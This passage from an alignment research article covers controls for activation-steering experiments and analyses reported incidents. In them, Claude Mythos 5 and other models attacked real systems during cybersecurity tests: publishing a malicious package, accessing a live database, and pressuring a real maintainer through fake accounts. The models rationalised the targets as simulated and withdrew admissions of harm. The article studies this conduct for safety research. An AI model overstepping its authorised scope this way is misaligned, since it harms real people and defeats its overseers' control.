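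A control vector can also be built the same way as the harm vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extracted vectors from models after insecure fine-tuning in a narrow domain. Adding these vectors to the original model caused misaligned answers on many subjects, more often than the fine-tuning itself did. Vectors from secure fine-tuning did not cause comparable increases, so the effect probably did not come simply from adding a fine-tuning vector. Many of the harmful answers were fluent, so checking for gibberish would not have caught them.

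### Later layers that compensate

When an experimenter removes a signal, later layers may partly replace it. Suppose the harm signal normally lowers the action margin by 3. Ablating it at layer 30 removes that effect, but a component at layer 40 then uses the configuration file again and lowers the margin by 2. The margin rises by only 1 instead of 3, so the experimenter underestimates how much the signal mattered.

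This compensation differs from a second copy of the signal that was already active, because the component at layer 40 contributed nothing until the ablation. To detect compensation, the experimenter can measure the harm signal at every layer after the ablated one to see whether it returns. If one component restores it, holding that component at its value from the ordinary run should make the margin rise by the full 3. Holding every later layer fixed would be a mistake, because it would also block the normal routes from the signal to the action.

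Later layers can counteract an added vector as well. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. The author asked the models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering them towards "owl". As the steering strength increased, smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still solve simple coding problems, but larger models became incoherent first. On two other questions, tried on the three smaller models, the useful range of steering strengths also narrowed as model size increased.

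The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so one vector is less able to override them. A commenter instead attributes the resistance to self-repair, a network's tendency to make up for damaged parts. The test used five coding questions and very simple vectors, and steering against a well-known fact may be unusually hard. Still, the test suggests a problem for the backup example. If the agent has correctly recalled that a folder is a duplicate, later layers may restore that fact while the experimenter tries to make the deletion look harmful. An unchanged action would then be evidence that the recalled fact is hard to override rather than that the agent is indifferent to harm.

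### Routes and states that ordinary sessions never use

Makelov and colleagues identified the problem that a patch can activate a dormant route, which can be shown with a stream of just two entries. Suppose the first entry tracks harm but no later layer uses it, while the second affects the action but is always 0 in practice. The original state is (0, 0), and the donor state from the cautious session is (4, 0).

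Copying the whole donor state does not change the action, because only the unused entry changes. Suppose the experimenter instead patches only along the direction (0.71, 0.71), which has length one. The donor's signal along it is 4 × 0.71 = 2.8. Copying that amount into the original session gives about (2, 2). The second entry is now 2, although it was 0 in both sessions, and the agent's action changes. A probe along this direction would separate the two sessions perfectly, and the patch would appear to confirm that the agent uses what the probe reads.

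Wu and colleagues dispute one real case, but the arithmetic shows that the problem is possible in principle, so an experimenter needs to check each patch. In this example, the experimenter can find the dormant route by comparing the narrow patch with the whole-state patch, as Tanyel and Ayvaz propose.

A steered state can also be abnormal even if the harm signal itself stays within its usual range. Suppose the harm signal and the model's representation of a missing copy normally rise and fall together, with a correlation *ρ* of 0.9. Measure each in standard deviations from its average and call them *x* and *y*. A standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance *D*, takes the correlation into account:

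*D*² = (*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²)/(1 − *ρ*²)

If both signals are at 2, *D* is 2.1. If steering raises the harm signal to 2 but leaves the other at its average of 0, *D* is 4.6. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the model has probably never encountered the combination, and later layers may handle it unpredictably. A commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that this gets worse in larger models, because their ordinary activations may form a more complex shape, and simple addition is likely to move an activation outside it.

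The experimenter can compare the distance for steered states with the distances for real sessions, using a few dozen of the main directions of variation to keep the estimate stable. If only very unusual states stop the deletion, the result is weak evidence about ordinary harm knowledge. Copying a complete state from a real session avoids impossible combinations within that state, but the state may still conflict with the earlier tokens, which come from a different session.

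### Models that detect the steering

An agent might also stop because something about its own processing seems wrong. Researchers study this by adding the vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations and asking whether it detects an injected thought. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting in its trained assistant role. Ablating refusal directions raised the detection rate from 11% to 64% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7%. So when a model denies noticing anything, this may be partly because training made it reluctant to say otherwise.

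*Latent Introspection* tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by injecting concepts earlier in the conversation. The model denied the injection in its answers, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of it that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work increased its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

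Other researchers doubt that this is real self-monitoring. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injection also pushes a model towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions, and argues that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing experiments on many models and found the overall results "fairly messy", with other factors explaining much of the apparent ability.

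The dispute matters less for a test of harm knowledge than for claims about introspection. An injected vector may make the agent more likely to ask the operator a question, whether it makes the agent suspicious or just more inclined to say "yes". The experimenter can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about confusion, tampering or strange thoughts. The experimenter could also look for control vectors that produce such remarks as often as the harm vector does, and check whether they prevent as many deletions. Asking the agent directly whether it noticed anything strange is less useful, because it could wrongly deny it or say "yes" only because of a bias towards that answer.

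### Controls for the backup

The following order starts with the broadest rival explanations, so an experimenter can stop early if the effect turns out not to be specific.

1. Steer with 100 random directions of the same length, at the same layer and tokens. If the harm direction lowers the action margin more than nearly all of them, the size of the push does not explain the effect. A vector with an unrelated meaning still might.
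2. Build unrelated vectors by the same method as the harm direction. One set should use a configuration file that names a folder as recently renamed, with sessions in which the renamed folder is or is not the large one. If this vector has little effect, a match between the file and the folder list is not enough to stop the deletion. Other unrelated vectors should come from ordinary contrasts, such as the two bookshelves. These controls leave open whether harm or a closely related concept is responsible.
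3. Give the steered agent a harmless task of equal difficulty. It could search the same folders, read the same configuration file and write a list of files in an old format, using as many commands as the deletion task. The task should not include a deletion, because a stronger harm signal might reasonably make an agent hesitate over any deletion. Without steering, the agent should write the final command about as often as it deletes the backup, since the effect of a shift in the margin depends on the starting rate. If the steered agent still finishes this task, general damage and a general reluctance to act are unlikely explanations. Refusal of risky requests remains possible.
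4. Steer with vectors for refusal, fear and difficulty at the same length, then with the harm direction after removing its overlap with each of them. This tests whether a neighbouring concept is doing the work, though only for the neighbours that the experimenter has thought of.
5. Ask a copy of the steered agent which command would be best to run next and, separately, which would be worst. List the options in both orders. An agent that recognises the harm should name deletion only as the worst. If it gives the same command both times, or always picks the first option, steering has changed which words it produces rather than how it judges them.
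6. Repeat the test at several doses and with the sign reversed, noting what the agent does each time. This can reveal a vector whose effect changes in kind with its size. It cannot rule out a vector that does the wrong thing consistently.
7. Patch in the whole state from the session with the "only copy" note and compare the effect with that of the harm signal alone. If the two agree, a dormant route is less likely. Measure how unusual the steered state is as well, since a natural patch can work while the steering works for a different reason.
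8. After ablation, read the harm signal at the later layers. This shows whether an unchanged action could be due to compensation, at least for the part of the signal that the probe can detect.
9. Compare remarks about tampering or confusion under the harm vector and the controls. If they are equally common but only the harm vector stops the deletion, suspicion of steering is not a sufficient explanation. Suspicion that the agent never writes down could still contribute.

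Steering can pass all of these controls and still change the action because the model expects the operator to object, rather than because it represents harm. Losing the only copy of a backup is harmful and would also anger the operator, so the same sessions contain both. To separate them, the experimenter needs cases where only one is present. For example, the operator might approve the loss of a folder that belongs to another team, or forbid the deletion of a worthless file for sentimental reasons. A harm direction should be more active in the first case, and a disapproval direction in the second.

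## Applying the distinctions to the Claude Mythos 5 incidents

In a cybersecurity test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then accessed a security company's live database. It had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated.

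Anthropic at first accepted those statements and concluded that the model had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In a longer assessment in September, it withdrew that claim and concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards the view that the internet was simulated.

This adds a fourth explanation to unretrieved, under-weighted and outweighed knowledge. An agent can know that malicious code harms people and give that knowledge its usual weight, yet expect no harm because it thinks nobody real is affected. In the earlier model of the choice, the harm signal would be

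*k* = *pH*

where *p* is the probability the agent gives to the target being real, and *H* is the signal it would have if it were certain. If *p* is much lower than the evidence supports, the belief is biased. A reminder that such attacks are harmful would not help this agent, because it could agree and carry on.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the session on its own, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the session, the agent clearly made that judgment only three times, or for 1% of its actions. For 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and for 27% it did not address whether the system was real.

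The comparison slightly favors the copies, because a direct question prompted them to consider whether the system was real, and they had not read the instruction saying there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. But in most cases the agent did form a view on whether the system was real, and that view was usually wrong. This fits a biased belief better than a failure to think about the issue.

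Knowledge of the harm was also active at least once. Early in the session, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable. It then became fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

The explanation may have changed during the session. The researchers paused the transcript at several points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the agent published the package, around action 1,400. The knowledge was therefore at least easy to retrieve at the start and did not prevent the decision, as one would expect if it was under-weighted or outweighed. A biased belief fits the later answers better.

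However, the answers are an imperfect measure of *p*. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

### Editing the transcript

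Anthropic also replayed the session from chosen points after changing what the agent had just read. At one point, just before the agent committed to the upload, Anthropic added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of runs in which the agent's reasoning noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

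The agent's statements about the target changed and its actions did not, but this is weaker evidence against a biased belief than it seems, because an agent that says the target "might be real" could still have a low *p*. If *G* = 2, *w* = 2 and *H* = 3, raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.9 would cut the chance of the upload from 85% to 3%, but raising it to 0.2 would cut it only to 69%. Another result suggests that the smaller change is closer to the truth. When the researchers ended the replayed runs by asking about real-world impact, the signs of reality raised acknowledgement only from 10% to 17%, with overlapping error bars. The edits may have made the agent hedge in its reasoning without raising *p* much.

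A single line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica had a much larger effect. Uploads by the original route fell to zero, although in 22% of runs Mythos 5 looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. This counts against under-weighted knowledge as the explanation, because the agent held back once it was told the host was real. But the line may also have lowered *G*, since uploading a package to a host outside the exercise might no longer seem a way to complete the task.

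Reminders about scope worked only briefly. The researchers inserted a message at different distances from a harmful action. The message said that only systems named in the task were in scope.

| Agent's turns between reminder and action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The margin in favour of continuing rises from −2.2 in the first row to 0.4 in the fourth. The reminder was still in the transcript, so the agent had not lost the information. The information may have become less active with distance, which would be a retrieval failure, or the agent's own steps may have strengthened its tendency to continue the task, which would mean the information was outweighed. The steps after the reminder came from the original session, so the transcript showed an agent that had already ignored the instruction, and the model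 may instead have continued that pattern.

Another incident is a better candidate for unretrieved knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and it wrote that the site was real. In replays, a record showing that the business was years old hardly changed how often Opus 4.7 acted against the site (69% before and 67% after). A banner saying access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays, yet when the researchers asked who had authorised the access, it always conceded that nobody had. The banner supplied new information as well as a reminder, so retrieval alone may not explain its effect.

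### Natural-language readings of activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for differences between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it represented. The first was Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which the company had also used in June. The second was the template lens (T-lens), which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a large collection of text.

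Mythos 5 explicitly referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA's text contained a signal that the environment was real, but the surrounding reasoning did not. In the T-lens readings, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were active slightly more often when the agent was calling the environment simulated (11.6% of token positions) than in matched text (8.2%).

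If these readings are right, the agent had doubts that it did not write down. Its belief would then be less firm than it appeared, and it would be more likely that its knowledge of the harm was under-weighted or outweighed. Anthropic treats the readings as inconclusive on their own, because NLAs can invent details and the T-lens gives only scores for single words. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one example, the NLA described a real payment page that had just loaded, but it might use the same word for a convincing imitation. Running the NLA on sessions that were actually simulated would show how unusual a 19% rate is.

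The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), repeated readings contained signs of rationalisation, such as a phrase about building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the NLA may have been describing the text rather than a hidden motive. For an internal research model involved in another incident, the researchers found no reliable signs of rationalisation in answers where the model admitted that its targets were real and chose to stop. This is a useful control, but those answers contained no argument for continuing, so it does not rule out the possibility that the NLA was only describing the text.

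### The attack on a software maintainer

A second incident occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models with internet access. The institute catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside the institute's own investigation, reports such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

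iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent wrote that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real, but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise. A single value of *p* therefore cannot describe the agent's belief, because it could accept that the website was real and still expect to harm nobody.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much evidence would make the model stop. In long sessions, a summary written by the model replaces the earlier transcript. The researchers took such a summary from just before the model submitted the code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. For each number of clarifications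 tested, they ran the model 25 times from the edited summary, for up to 50 turns per run, with simulated tool results. They also asked it separately about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would cause harm. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. These figures count preparing an attack as continuing it.

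The agent clearly had the information, so lack of knowledge does not explain its actions. The gap between its answers and its actions is weaker evidence about the other three explanations, because asking about harm also reminds the agent of it. The written reasoning suggests more than one cause. Across the models tested, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs mentioned harm to real people or systems at any point. The remaining runs are consistent with the model failing to retrieve what it knew, though a model may represent a harm without writing about it. In runs that did mention harm, the models often added that the people or the environment were simulated.

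Six of seven models attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 was still unusual in how often it attacked. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's October replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

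Järviniemi and colleagues attribute part of this to motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They also questioned Mythos 5 after each turn in the runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack progressed, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. But a model reviewing the tool results found evidence against any link to the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one.

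If that account is correct, biased belief and outweighed knowledge partly overlap as explanations. The pull of the task may first lower *p* and so weaken the harm signal before the agent makes its final choice. An experimenter who measured *k* only at that choice would find it low and might conclude that the agent had failed to retrieve the knowledge.

One line stopped the package upload, but 16 clarifications did not stop this attack. The line was in the latest tool output, whereas the clarifications were spread through a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps. The agent had also acted against the maintainer before this attack. Both differences are consistent with the fading effect of the scope reminders. The section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" did stop most runs, but it was an order, and an agent can obey an order without giving any weight to the harm.

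The investigation also included 100 invented scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it did not try, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5's mainly cited scope or harm. This suggests that harm knowledge had little effect on many of Mythos 5's decisions, either because the signal was weak or because it carried little weight. All of these runs were simulated, so a model that said so was correct, but Mythos 5 considered the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9% of the replicated attacks.

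### What steering and patching would add

Anthropic read activations in its September assessment but intervened only on text, and Järviniemi and colleagues worked only with text. Neither steered or patched a harm direction or a realism direction, which tracks whether the model represents its surroundings as real. Anthropic had already steered a risk feature in Mythos Preview, so the method is available.

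Text edits change several things at once. The line that stopped the upload described the host as real, but also implied that it was outside the exercise. Steering could raise the realism signal in small steps without adding a sentence. Ablation could remove the harm signal, which is hard to do by editing text because the model learned in training that malicious code is harmful.

The decision to commit to the upload is a good place for the test, because the agent acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, so the rate could rise or fall. The existing replays also provide source runs for patching. An experimenter could copy only the realism signal from a run with the explicit line into a run without it. If that prevented the upload, the line probably worked by changing the agent's belief. If preventing the upload required copying the whole state, the line may have worked by making the upload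 seem useless.

| Result | Explanation it favours | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| More realism prevents the upload | Biased belief | The upload no longer seems to help with the task |
| More harm signal prevents it, but more realism does not | Unretrieved or outweighed | The vector triggers refusal in general |
| Less harm signal makes it more common | Outweighed, if the signal began at its usual strength | The ablation removes caution in general |
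| Neither direction matters, but a direction for the action itself does | Under-weighted | The directions miss the form of the information that the model uses |

Steering along a realism direction would need careful controls, because a model can understand "simulated" in two ways. If it thinks the targets are fake, an attack seems harmless. If it thinks researchers are testing its alignment, it may behave better. Steering towards "real" could weaken both beliefs, and their opposite effects on the attack rate might cancel out. The unchanged rate would then look like evidence of under-weighted knowledge. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of the invented scenarios, so the problem may be small for this model, but newer Claude models mentioned one much more often.

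Steering also could not establish whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed what it wrote, because steering might change a belief or only the model's readiness to state it, and either could change the next command. It could not explain how the bias arose in training either, which requires comparing versions of the model that were trained differently. Anthropic made one such comparison by training another version from a shared starting point partway through training, using more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1.
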